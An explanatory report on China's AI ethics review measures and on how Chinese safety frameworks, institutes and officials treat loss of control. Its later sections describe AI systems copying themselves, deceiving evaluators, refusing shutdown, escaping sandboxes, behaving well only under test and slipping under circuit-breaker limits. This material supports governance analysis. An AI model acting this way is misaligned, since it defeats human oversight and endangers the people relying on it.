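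| Who must have a committee | Organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" | Organisations that the 2023 measures oblige to have one |
| Risks the applicant must assess | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected use |
| Privacy | No separate criterion | One of six criteria |
| Emergencies | Developers can take timely remedial measures | Developers have a plan |
| Service centres | Could review a project and later re-examine it | May not do both for the same project |
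| Laws named for penalties | One | Four |

The most serious change from the draft is the removal of "misuse, and abuse". The expected uses of a voice-cloning model may be harmless, such as reading audiobooks, but it could obviously be misused for telephone fraud. The draft would have required its developers to assess both. Applicants no longer have to raise the risk of fraud, although a committee can still ask about it because it has to weigh a project's risks against its benefits.

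Service centres review projects for organisations that can't do it themselves, and the authorities may also hire them for the second review that high-risk projects need. The new rule on these centres improves on the draft, under which the same centre could have done both reviews of a project.

The change to the committee requirement also closes a loophole, since a company could have claimed that it lacked the prerequisites. The requirement now depends on the research. Under the 2023 measures, an organisation working on AI must have a committee if its research touches ethically "sensitive" areas. But neither set of measures defines "sensitive", so a company can still try to avoid the requirement by arguing that its research doesn't qualify. Geopolitechs writes that all universities, institutes and companies developing AI need a committee, which goes further than the text.

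### Who sits on a committee

A committee has at least seven members, who serve for up to five years and may serve again. They must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, as well as people of different genders and people from outside the organisation. At least five members must attend each meeting, which is probably why SESEC gives five as the typical minimum size of a committee.

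Approval requires two-thirds of the members present, which means four votes out of five or five out of seven. The measures set no minimum number of outsiders. If a company appointed five employees and two outsiders, the employees could approve a project even if both outsiders objected. The company also supplies the committee's staff, offices and money, though it must let the committee work independently.

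Organisations without a suitable committee and researchers without an employer hand the review to a service centre. Local authorities and ministries may set up these centres at existing institutions and must supervise them.

### A companion chatbot under review

Suppose a private company is developing a chatbot that remembers its users' troubles and comforts them. The project leader applies to the company's committee with a plan, a risk assessment and a signed promise to respect research ethics. The plan covers the project's aims, staff and funding, how the algorithm works, where the data comes from, the tests, and the expected users. The risk assessment must include ways to detect problems early and an emergency plan. The main risk here is that lonely users become dependent on the chatbot and withdraw from other people. A sharp rise in the hours someone spends with it could serve as a warning,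 and the emergency plan should cover a user who talks about suicide.

If the company tests the chatbot on volunteers, the 2023 rules on human participants apply too. The company then has to get the volunteers' informed consent, recruit them fairly, and take special care of vulnerable people.

The committee then chooses a procedure. Two members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, or a small change to an approved plan. In a public emergency, the committee should generally finish its review within 72 hours. A product designed to affect people's emotions would presumably go through the general procedure, which requires a meeting.

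At that meeting, the members consider six matters:

1. Human well-being: whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
2. Fairness and justice: whether the choice of training data and the design are reasonable, and whether the developers have acted against bias and "algorithmic exploitation".
3. Controllability and trustworthiness: whether the system copes with unusual conditions and interference, whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation, and whether the developers have plans for monitoring and emergencies.
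4. Transparency and explainability: whether the developers disclose the system's purpose, workings and risks, and use effective techniques to make it easier to explain.
5. Accountability: whether logs record enough to trace what happened at each stage, and whether the staff are qualified.
6. Privacy: whether the developers protect personal data throughout.

Well-being is much harder to judge than the logs or the handling of personal data, which an engineer could check fairly easily. The chatbot might comfort a thousand people and make fifty of them dependent, and the Measures give no guidance on whether that is an acceptable balance. Control is also hard to judge, because a user who can close the app at any moment literally has control but may find it hard to leave if the chatbot pleads with them to stay.

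Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on ethics for the industrial and IT sector, believes researchers must turn abstract principles into measurable technical indicators (Zhu, 2026, *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*). Until they do, two competent committees could reach opposite decisions about the same chatbot.

The committee has 30 days to decide, or longer in complicated cases. It can approve the project, reject it, or send it back for revision. Geopolitechs translates the third option as "approval after modification", but the Chinese text, *xiugai hou zaishen*, means that the committee reviews the project again after the changes. If the committee told the company to remove the pleading messages, the company would need another decision before starting work. The 2023 measures do let a committee approve a project with modifications, and the list of decisions in the 2026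 text is open-ended, so a committee may still have that option for minor changes.

A company that disagrees with a committee's decision has three working days to appeal to that same committee. If the appeal is well founded, the committee decides again within seven working days.

### The high-risk list

Approval by the committee is only preliminary if the project is on a list in the annex to the Measures. Outside experts must then examine it as well. The list has three items:

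1. Human-machine fusion systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, or life and health.
2. Models, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness.
3. Highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where there are risks to safety or personal health.

The companion chatbot fits part of the first item, since it is meant to affect emotions. It is less clear whether it is a "human-machine fusion system", because the Measures don't define the term. The term suggests a close physical connection, as with a brain implant or a powered limb, but the 2023 list has a separate item for clinical studies of invasive brain-computer interfaces, so "fusion" must cover something more. SESEC leaves out "fusion" and describes the item as covering systems that significantly influence behaviour, psychological states or health, which would certainly include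 the chatbot.

The ministries' other statements suggest that it belongs on the list. When MIIT launched its pilot scheme in May 2026, Xinhua named emotional dependence among the ethical risks that had become more prominent. The second item might also apply if the chatbot had millions of users and talked with them about politics. A cautious company would assume that its product was on the list.

A company would first have to pass its own committee's review and then apply for the re-examination. State-owned companies under the central government, and universities, institutes and hospitals directly under central bodies, apply to the responsible ministry. A private company applies to its provincial authority. The authority appoints a panel of at least five experts, who must declare any direct interest in the project. Members of the company's own committee may not take part. The panel's decision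 requires a two-thirds majority of all its members, and the company should receive the panel's opinion within 30 days.

The panel mainly checks whether the committee's opinion complies with the rules and whether the committee assessed the risks reasonably. It does not repeat the full review. Under the 2023 measures, it should also consider "the requirements of technology development" and the state of Chinese science, which gives a panel a reason to be lenient with a project that China considers important. The company's committee then makes the final decision, but it can't ignore a refusal, because carrying out listed research without passing re-examination is a violation.

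### The exemption for registered services

Article 26 may let a company skip re-examination by outside experts. It exempts AI that already needs registration, filing or official approval, for example as a generative AI service, if ethical compliance is a condition of that process. The 2023 measures had a similar exemption, but their only example was administrative approval, which is usually a more demanding procedure than filing.

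MIIT's science and technology department presents the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), its explanation of the Measures. The exemption makes sense when a filing examines the same problem as an ethics review, but a filing may examine a different one. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes rules on recommendation algorithms that require filing and a security assessment from services able to influence public opinion. Such an assessment might detect politically sensitive answers without showing whether users become dependent.

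The effect of exempting the companion chatbot from expert review may depend on newer rules. Han Kun's overview ends its history of AI regulation with measures on human-like interactive services, issued in 2026. Skipping the expert panel would matter little if officials check for emotional dependence under those measures, but if they check only content, the exemption would remove the only mandatory outside review of the chatbot's main risk.

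Geopolitechs also claims that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm. None of the 37 articles contains that requirement, so if it exists, it comes from another rule.

### After approval

Once the chatbot is approved, the company has 30 days to register the project on a national platform run by MOST. The project leader must report any change in the risks. The committee must generally do follow-up reviews of listed projects at least every six months, and of others at least every twelve months. It can suspend or end a project. If the company gave the chatbot a voice and a much better memory, and users became far more attached to it, the committee would have to review the project again and the outside experts would have to re-examine it. By 31 March each year, the company must also report on its listed projects and the committee's work.

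Geopolitechs compares this continuing supervision to the regulation of medicines. The follow-up is similar, but most AI projects need approval only from the developer's own committee, whereas a drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a medicine.

The main violations listed in the 2023 measures are obtaining approval through fraud or forgery (as with the forged forms in the case of the gene-edited babies), starting without approval, going beyond what the committee approved, and obstructing a review. Anyone may report a violation. The organisation itself investigates first, but if it or its head is suspected, the case goes to the department above the organisation or, if there is no such department, to the provincial science authority.

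As SESEC points out, the 2026 Measures contain no penalties of their own. Officials must rely on the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress. This works best when an ethical failure is also a failure to protect data. If the chatbot company kept its users' data safe but hid a study showing that heavy users grew lonelier, the three laws on networks and data would be of little use, and officials would have to turn to the Science and Technology Progress Law.

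### Would AGI or loss of control trigger a review?

The 2026 Measures do not mention AGI, superintelligence, self-improving AI or loss of control. Research on these topics is subject to review only if it falls under the Measures' general wording.

Research needs an ordinary review when it "may pose" ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. An AI that nobody could stop would clearly endanger most of these. But under the 2023 measures, the organisation first assesses for itself whether its research falls within the rules. Developers who feared losing control of their system would have to apply for review, while those who thought this risk unrealistic might conclude that they didn't need to apply on that ground.

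If a committee did review the project, its most useful criterion would be controllability, which requires that users can control, guide and intervene in the system. A system that resisted its users' commands would fail. The criterion is narrower than the 2021 Norms, though, which give people the right to stop an AI system at any time. It covers users' intervention in "basic" operations, and includes nothing about a system that copies itself elsewhere or behaves well only while people are testing it. The committee can also end a project by ordering researchers to stop work, but that doesn't help if the system no longer obeys them.

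The high-risk list's coverage of advanced AI is somewhat accidental. The third item covers highly autonomous systems, but only those meant for dangerous settings. It would apply to AI that controls trains or decides on surgery. It would probably not cover a laboratory's internal system that writes code for its own successor, because programming isn't ordinarily considered a dangerous setting. A company under commercial pressure is unlikely to volunteer the argument that self-improvement makes the laboratory itself dangerous.

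The second item probably covers more, since a highly capable language model can influence opinion. In that case, outside experts would examine the model because of its effect on the public. They could still raise loss of control, because the 2023 measures allow a panel to consider anything else it thinks necessary, but they would not be required to.

Autonomous weapons may also be outside the list. The science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission co-issued the 2023 measures, but none of the ten bodies that issued the 2026 measures is military. A civilian provincial panel probably would not have a say over such weapons.

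One reasonable explanation for the omission is that an ordinary ethics committee would struggle to decide whether a model might escape control. Officials may also have thought that the subject belonged in technical safety standards. They are more concerned with present harms, since MIIT's explanation gives algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as its examples of ethical risk. Wei likewise wants more work on explainable AI, fairness monitoring and deepfake detection. Work on explainability would also help with long-term risk, but neither he nor MIIT's department makes that connection.

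Both the 2023 and the 2026 lists come with a promise to adjust them as needed, so MIIT and MOST could add self-improving AI without rewriting the Measures. They have been slow to use this power. The three items on the 2026 list are almost word for word the last three of the seven on the 2023 list, although AI changed a great deal in between. Ignorance of the debate is unlikely to explain the delay, since Yang and colleagues' 2026 report on superintelligence lists an adviser from the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which works under MIIT. That report came out after the Measures, so a later version of the list may yet include self-improving AI.

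### What is known about practice

Evidence on how the committees work is scarce. Yang and Du observed in *The Ethical Washing in AI and Its Governance* (January 2025) that many technology companies had set up AI ethics committees, but that there were few reports of how these operated or what they achieved. MIIT's April 2026 explanation describes the procedure in detail but does not give the number of committees, refusals or sanctions.

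Officials should have some of these figures, because every organisation has to register its committee on the national platform within 30 days of creating it, and MOST shares the records on AI with the other ministries. But neither set of measures requires anyone to publish the decisions, so outsiders can't tell how often committees reject projects. A low rejection rate would also be hard to interpret, since committees might be timid or developers might have dropped their worst ideas before applying.

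The pilot of May 2026 includes help for organisations setting up ethics committees, which suggests that many of those that needed one still lacked it, although the duty had been in force since December 2023. The pilot runs in provinces that already host national zones for AI innovation, and Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched pilot programme for ethics review* (2026) notes that it includes companies. According to Xinhua, the provinces are also to refine their own rules, look into building service centres, carry out reviews, and turn what they learn into technical standards. MIIT also wants a national network to monitor ethical risks, training materials and regular courses.

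The provinces chosen for the experiment are convenient because they have many projects to review. Their authorities also want their AI companies to grow. MIIT is in a similar position, since it promotes the industry whose ethics it supervises, and the industry's healthy development is one of the Measures' stated purposes.

China's long-planned national science and technology ethics society, an academic body, began work at Fudan University in Shanghai on 27 November 2026. Its first president is Mei Hong, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026), Mei said it would work on norms and standards, give professional advice, organise training and connect scientists with scholars in the humanities. The society could help committees reach more consistent decisions, but none of the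 tasks he listed involves deciding on individual projects or punishing anyone.

### Reviewing oneself

The most obvious criticism is that organisations review themselves. A company appoints the committee, pays for it, hears appeals through it and is the first to investigate when something goes wrong. Employees on the committee may worry that voting against a profitable product could hurt their careers, whatever the rules on independence.

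Self-review has practical advantages, and hospitals and universities in many countries use a similar system. People inside an organisation understand the technology and hear about a project early, while it is still easy to change. A ministry that tried to review every AI project in China would need an enormous staff or would delay projects. But it matters whether outsiders also review the projects where the organisation has most to gain from a lenient decision.

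Expert re-examination helps with this to some extent, because the authority chooses the panel rather than the company. The ban on reviewing and re-examining the same project also helps. But the panel sees only projects on the list, and the company's own committee decides which projects belong there. A lenient committee can therefore avoid outside review by reading "fusion" narrowly. Officials could reduce this problem by checking a random sample of the projects that committees left off the list, and the provincial pilots would be a good place to try it.

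Service centres are more independent than a company's committee, but a centre that depends on commissions has a reason to keep its clients happy, and the Measures contain no rules on fees. Supervision by the local authority might stop centres from favouring their clients, or the authority's own interest in rapid growth might also influence the reviews.

### Public order

CSET's introduction to the 2025 draft implies another criticism, that ethics review protects the Party's rule as well as the public. The Measures do not mention the Party, but the grounds for review include risks to public order, and the high-risk list includes any system able to mobilise opinion.

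Such systems merit review under any government, because a model that can change the minds of millions could spread panic or help a fraudster. The item is also neutral on its face, since it depends on what a system can do and would cover a tool for official propaganda as much as one for dissidents. In practice, however, ministries and provincial authorities choose the experts, so a panel seems very unlikely to refuse a propaganda system that those authorities wanted, but could easily refuse a chatbot that spoke too freely about protests.

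If a panel has 30 days to examine a powerful language model, and its members know that a political mistake would bring trouble, they will probably spend most of their time on what the model says about politics. They might pay little attention to whether it deceives testers, although that could matter more in the long run.

### Ethics washing

Yang Jin and Du Yanyong, two philosophers at Tongji University in Shanghai, study ethics washing, a danger for both principles and committees. It is the digital counterpart of greenwashing, in which a company misleads customers about how environmentally friendly it is. The philosopher Luciano Floridi introduced the idea as "ethics bluewashing". In Yang and Du's analysis, a company facing an ethical problem takes an action that doesn't solve it, then uses misleading information to make the action look like a solution.

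For the companion chatbot, the problem is emotional dependence. The company might add a daily message reminding users that they are talking to a machine. Yang and Du's definition of ethics washing requires both a hypocritical motive and a false result. The company would meet it if its own tests showed that the message made no difference and it still presented the message to the committee as its safeguard, but not if it sincerely believed the message worked. An outsider who sees a useless safeguard can't tell whether the company is ethics washing or mistaken without knowing what the company knew.

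Some consider ethics washing easier to hide than greenwashing. Most people agree that protecting the environment is good, but there are many competing sets of AI principles, and a company can pick whichever suits a product it has already built, which Floridi calls ethics shopping. The Measures may leave room for something similar, because organisations working together on a project can recognise one another's reviews and so could send it to the most lenient committee among them.

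Yang and Du blame companies only partly, because consumers and officials who are anxious about AI create a market for reassurance. Checking whether a product deserves its ethical reputation takes a lot of resources, and the developer knows far more about the product than anyone else, so people often settle for the appearance of ethics. A government that counted new committees without examining their decisions would encourage the same thing.

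Most of Yang and Du's examples are Western, including Microsoft's layoff of an ethics team and Google's dismissal of the researcher Timnit Gebru. They also discuss the European guidelines of 2019. An early draft contained red lines against lethal autonomous weapons, the social scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people can't understand or control. The final version left them out after technology companies lobbied against them. By Yang and Du's count, only four of the 52 experts in the group that drafted the guidelines were ethicists. The case shows that limits on uncontrollable AI can be dropped in Europe too, but it doesn't show how often Chinese companies engage in ethics washing, and Yang and Du give no figures on that.

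Their remedies include more openness about how companies design and test their products, outside supervisors, public education and a larger role for ethicists. They expect ethics review to help as it matures, because it makes developers give the authorities information they would otherwise keep to themselves. The 2026 Measures, which appeared a year after their article, partly meet this expectation. A company must now describe its algorithm, data and tests to a committee, and to outside experts if the project is on the list. The company does not have to publish its application or the committee's reasons, so the public learns little more than before.

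## Loss of control in China's safety frameworks and safety institutes

The 2026 ethics review measures do not mention loss of control, but TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has written about it for years. TC260 covered it in a 2021 guide on the ethical security risks of AI, and has published a new version of its AI safety framework every September since 2024. The framework is voluntary, though officials have begun to turn parts of it into rules.

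Chinese writers use "loss of control" in different senses, and Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese literature has no established definition of it for AI. The glossary distinguishes between something no longer working as its rules or users require and people no longer being able to operate or manage it. A delivery robot that keeps driving into a wall fits only the first sense, because its owner can still take out the battery. The long-term worry is about systems that their owners couldn't stop.

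### The frameworks of 2024 and 2025

TC260 released the first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. The framework lists the risk of "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" last, in a part on ethics. TC260 (2024) wrote that AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself and become self-aware, "seeking for external power, and attempting to seize control from humans". The framework also uses "loss of control" for a more ordinary danger, a fault or an attack that disrupts AI in fields such as energy and traffic.

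The definition includes self-awareness, for which there is no agreed test, alongside behaviors that engineers can check for, such as a model copying itself or obtaining computing power without permission. A developer who believes that machines will never be conscious might dismiss the whole item, even though a system could do the rest without being self-aware.

TC260 paired each group of risks with technical measures, but those for ethical risks hardly address loss of control. They include screening data and outputs for discrimination and giving AI in key sectors efficient emergency controls. Other parts of the framework are more useful, advising developers to find reliable alignment algorithms, test models in sandboxes (closed environments isolated from other systems), and be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. TC260 also advised users in key sectors to keep AI under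 human control and be ready to switch quickly to manual methods. It wanted systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity to be registered, but did not specify the level.

Returning to an earlier version works well when a hospital's new scheduling software makes mistakes, but it wouldn't help against software that had already copied itself to someone else's servers.

TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. TC260 now wrote that "it cannot be excluded" that AI will make sudden, unexpected "leaps" in intelligence, creating "risks of vying with humanity for control" (translated in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). The steps leading to this, from obtaining resources to self-awareness, had hardly changed from the previous version.

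"Cannot be excluded" sounds milder than the 2024 statement that there is a risk, but a sudden leap would be harder to manage than steady progress. If a system became far more capable within days, agile governance would be too slow, and officials would need controls already in place.

TC260 added a governance principle on preventing loss of control, and an appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with human control. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), humans should "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages, and developers should consider circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when some measurement passes a limit, while one-click control leaves the decision to a person.

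If the AI running a power station started renting outside servers, a circuit breaker that monitors spending would stop it, but one that monitors only electricity output would not. Engineers have to guess in advance which measurement will reveal the problem, and a system with information about the limit could stay just below it.

Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The level depends on the system's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. A model that a laboratory used only to design its successor might score very high on intelligence and very low on scale. TC260 left regulators in each sector to adapt the scheme, and no sector is obviously responsible for such a model.

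Some Chinese experts thought the revision was important. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called it a "major leap" because the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy considerations. The Cyberspace Administration published Wang's commentary on its website, so it was presumably content with his interpretation. However, commentaries on an official site are unlikely to be very critical.

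### Version 3.0 and the problem of agents

TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September 2026. It prepared the text under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface to the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of this development will go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

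The two earlier versions described the danger as a future one involving self-awareness. The 2026 preface treats one possible cause, self-improvement, as already under way, and self-improvement doesn't depend on consciousness. That makes the problem easier to investigate, because a laboratory can measure how much of its research its own models do. But "attention and vigilance" doesn't specify when the laboratory should slow down.

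Version 3.0 is more specific about agents, AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. TC260 added an appendix on managing their risks, which a commentary on a Korean news site, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...*, compares to a personnel system. Under the appendix, an organisation should give each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, and a human should approve high-risk actions. When an agent is retired, the organisation should cancel its credentials and end any processes still running. The commentary adds that TC260 discusses real cases, including models that deceived evaluators and refused commands to shut down.

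These measures would make some of the behaviour TC260 described in 2024 harder. An agent without payment credentials can't easily rent a server, and clearing old processes would remove some forgotten copies. But the measures fail if an agent gets around its permissions. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report from September 2026, gives two recent examples. Escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face in July, and researchers said Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance about models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems.

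### From voluntary text to mandatory standard

The Cyberspace Administration described version 2.0 as a "technical document" of TC260 in an announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it, and some of the standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

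The labelling standards show that the system can work quickly, but Chinese officials already had a strong interest in controlling online content, so agents are a better test. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and MIIT issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk of agents. The Standard reports that developers must get better at discovering, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and have the final say.

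*网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Chinese engineering research centre for industrial control security, reported in July that the national standards authority had approved a plan to write a mandatory standard on basic safety requirements for AI agents. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first standard of its kind in the world. The bulletin also reported that the economic planning agency intended to speed up work on the long-awaited AI law.

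The word "operational" narrows the idea. If an agent deletes a company's accounts by mistake, the company can stop it and restore a backup. Nobody could do that after a superintelligence had taken over. But in either case people would need to detect and block bad behaviour early, so the agent rules could be useful practice.

| Document | Wording of the risk | Main measures | Force | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
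| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | AI may copy itself, become self-aware and try to "seize control from humans" | Alignment, sandbox tests, return to earlier versions | Voluntary | TC260 |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Sudden "leaps" may create "risks of vying with humanity for control" | Circuit breakers, one-click control, final human decision | Voluntary | Jiang; Sheehan and Singer |
| Agent policy, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" | Discover, interrupt, block and recover | Government policy; mandatory standard in preparation | The Standard |
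| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | A "self-accelerating" trend may outrun human foresight and control | Agent identities, few permissions, human approval of risky actions | Voluntary | TC260; OhmyNews |

### How CnAISDA came about

Other governments have set up AI safety institutes to test models and study their risks. China's counterpart, CnAISDA, is a much lighter organisation. A Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), traces CnAISDA's international origins to the November 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain. Britain and the United States announced their institutes there, and China joined other countries in a declaration that mentioned potentially catastrophic harm from AI.

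In June 2024 several Chinese speakers at a BAAI conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reports that two leading computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, publicly called for one a month later. The Communist Party's leaders also decided that July to establish a system for supervising AI safety, but didn't specify which risks it would cover. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become the institute, and people launched websites claiming to represent one. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed the United Nations a slide with a name very similar to CnAISDA's.

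CnAISDA made its public debut in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. MIRI dates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, which can't be right, because DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) discussed it on 6 February. MIRI may have confused the founding date with the publication date of the study by Singer and colleagues, which it cites and which came out on 16 June.

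Singer and colleagues name four people as important in building the association, but don't identify a single head. The four are Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng and Fu Ying. Yao and Xue are both at Tsinghua University, as are CnAISDA's address and telephone number. Yao has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xue chaired the national governance committee and advises the State Council. Fu, a former vice foreign minister, does not appear on CnAISDA's website, but she announced the association in Paris and defended it in a newspaper article.

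The members include Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies connected to MIIT. One of these, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support, or represent the interests of industry among people who worry about safety. By including many institutions, the government also avoided favoring one of them.

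### What CnAISDA can and cannot do

CnAISDA mainly represents China in discussions with foreign institutes. In June 2025 it had no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own, while the British institute had started with about £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* calls CnAISDA a loose network without a secretariat, and not really an organisation. CnAISDA doesn't test models, and nothing suggests that it could order a company to delay one.

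Some of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI, do test models. Their tests range from checking whether a model damages China's national image to checking whether it would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found that the quality of these tests was sometimes unclear.

Fu said the association had government support but didn't say which part of the government provided it. Singer and colleagues thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. The head of one of the commission's centres spoke at CnAISDA's session in Shanghai in July 2025, according to IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). This is weak evidence for their guess, since officials speak at many events they don't sponsor.

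At its launch, CnAISDA presented an international cooperation proposal in English and Chinese. The English version calls on scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds. Thresholds would commit people in advance to what counts as dangerous, rather than leaving warnings until someone becomes worried. CnAISDA's English name also puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order.

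The proposal also calls for the world to be able to curb the spread of dangerous models. That is difficult to combine with Fu's defence of open-source AI, which users can download and modify. She accepted that open-source models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find. Her argument is reasonable for ordinary faults, which many outside engineers can look for. It is less reassuring for a model that turns out to be uncontrollable, because the developer can't recall copies that users have already downloaded.

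At the July session in Shanghai, CnAISDA's members also presented company safety commitments. These were based on promises that 17 Chinese companies had made to an industry alliance in December 2024, with additions on international cooperation and the risks of the most advanced AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which helps run the scheme, promised to follow up with disclosure and testing. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek had signed the earlier version but was missing from the new one. It also reports that none of the Chinese signatories of the international commitments begun at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

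### Beijing-AISI and the Shanghai framework

More of the practical work takes place in local institutions. Zeng directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), the city's equivalent of a national AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues write that it appears to evaluate the safety of Chinese models. Zeng also takes part in national discussions through CnAISDA, and Beijing-AISI can do some of the technical work that CnAISDA can't.

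In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework, written with Concordia AI, for managing the risks of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. It published test results alongside the framework. The framework includes thresholds, which are levels of risk at which the developer must act. Chinese texts on loss of control often lack them. Developers at the Seoul summit had promised frameworks with such thresholds.

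A threshold is useful because it commits a laboratory to part of its release decision before it has a product to sell. For example, a laboratory might decide not to release a model that tries to copy itself to another computer in more than one of a hundred tests. If the finished model did so in three, the managers would have to delay the release or openly abandon the rule. Under TC260's call for "vigilance", they could watch the same result closely and release the model anyway.

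Thresholds also have weaknesses. A model can stay below them by recognising a test and behaving well. A laboratory that writes its own framework can also rewrite it, much as a company that appoints its own ethics committee can hope for a lenient decision. But the Shanghai laboratory belongs to CnAISDA and employs Wang, who praised TC260's 2025 framework, so its thresholds could reach official standards more easily than those of an outside group.

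### What the leaders have said

The people behind these institutions describe the risks more bluntly than the official documents do. According to MIRI, Yao predicted in June 2025 that large models would start deceiving people once they were intelligent enough, and he urged others to take existential risks seriously. A year earlier, he had argued for action at a conference in Shanghai, warning that people would be eliminated "if we don't do anything".

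Deception would weaken TC260's rule that humans approve risky actions. An agent could give a false account of its plan when asking for approval. The person would formally have the final decision but would be judging a different action from the one the agent planned.

Yao has also recently warned about people misusing AI. In April 2026 he and other scientists met in London and signed a statement on AI-assisted attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports their warning that groups with limited technical skill might acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.

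Later that month, Zeng and Xue joined US senator Bernie Sanders for a panel on the existential threat of AI. Zeng said there was no scientific evidence of "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough not to bring catastrophic risk". He and his colleagues had already published their plan for super co-alignment, so he evidently didn't regard it as a proven solution. Xue said the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be".

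Xue's and Zeng's concerns lead to different priorities. Even if Xue's problem were solved and every country signed the same agreement, Zeng's would remain, because governments can't require a safety method that nobody has found. They could agree to wait until somebody finds one, but that would take the kind of coordination Xue thinks is missing.

MIRI collected these statements from Yao, Zeng and Xue to show that China is willing to cooperate on AI, so it had a reason to choose striking ones. All three men have influence in Beijing, but none was announcing government policy.

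### The minister's list of risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was speaking for the government when he called for an AI risk control system in September 2026. English readers might take the phrase to mean a system for keeping AI under control. The risks in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) are mostly about what other people might do with AI:

- hostile forces could use it to spread political rumours and stir up conflict;
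- attackers could find weaknesses in computer systems more cheaply;
- foreign intelligence agencies could gather secrets, and careless Chinese users could give them away by using foreign products;
- other countries could deny China advanced technology;
- algorithms could help decide battles.

He also worried that AI was developing faster than laws and ethical standards. Reuters adds that he named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible dangers to critical infrastructure. Neither account mentions AI escaping human control. On this evidence, his concerns were political security, espionage, cyberattacks and competition between states.

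His proposals could still be useful for long-term safety. He wanted closer coordination among departments, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, faster legislation, and research on where AI is heading. The platform could detect agents that copy themselves as well as hostile propaganda, but what it monitored would depend on who ran it. The Ministry of State Security would probably prioritize espionage.

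### State policy or expert advice

Concern about loss of control appears to have entered state policy. The Cyberspace Administration, which has real power over companies, has guided TC260's frameworks, which have included preventing loss of control as a principle since 2025. The official account of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". In July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke of forestalling loss of control. The best evidence is the May 2026 policy on AI agents, because it places duties on developers and a mandatory standard is forthcoming.

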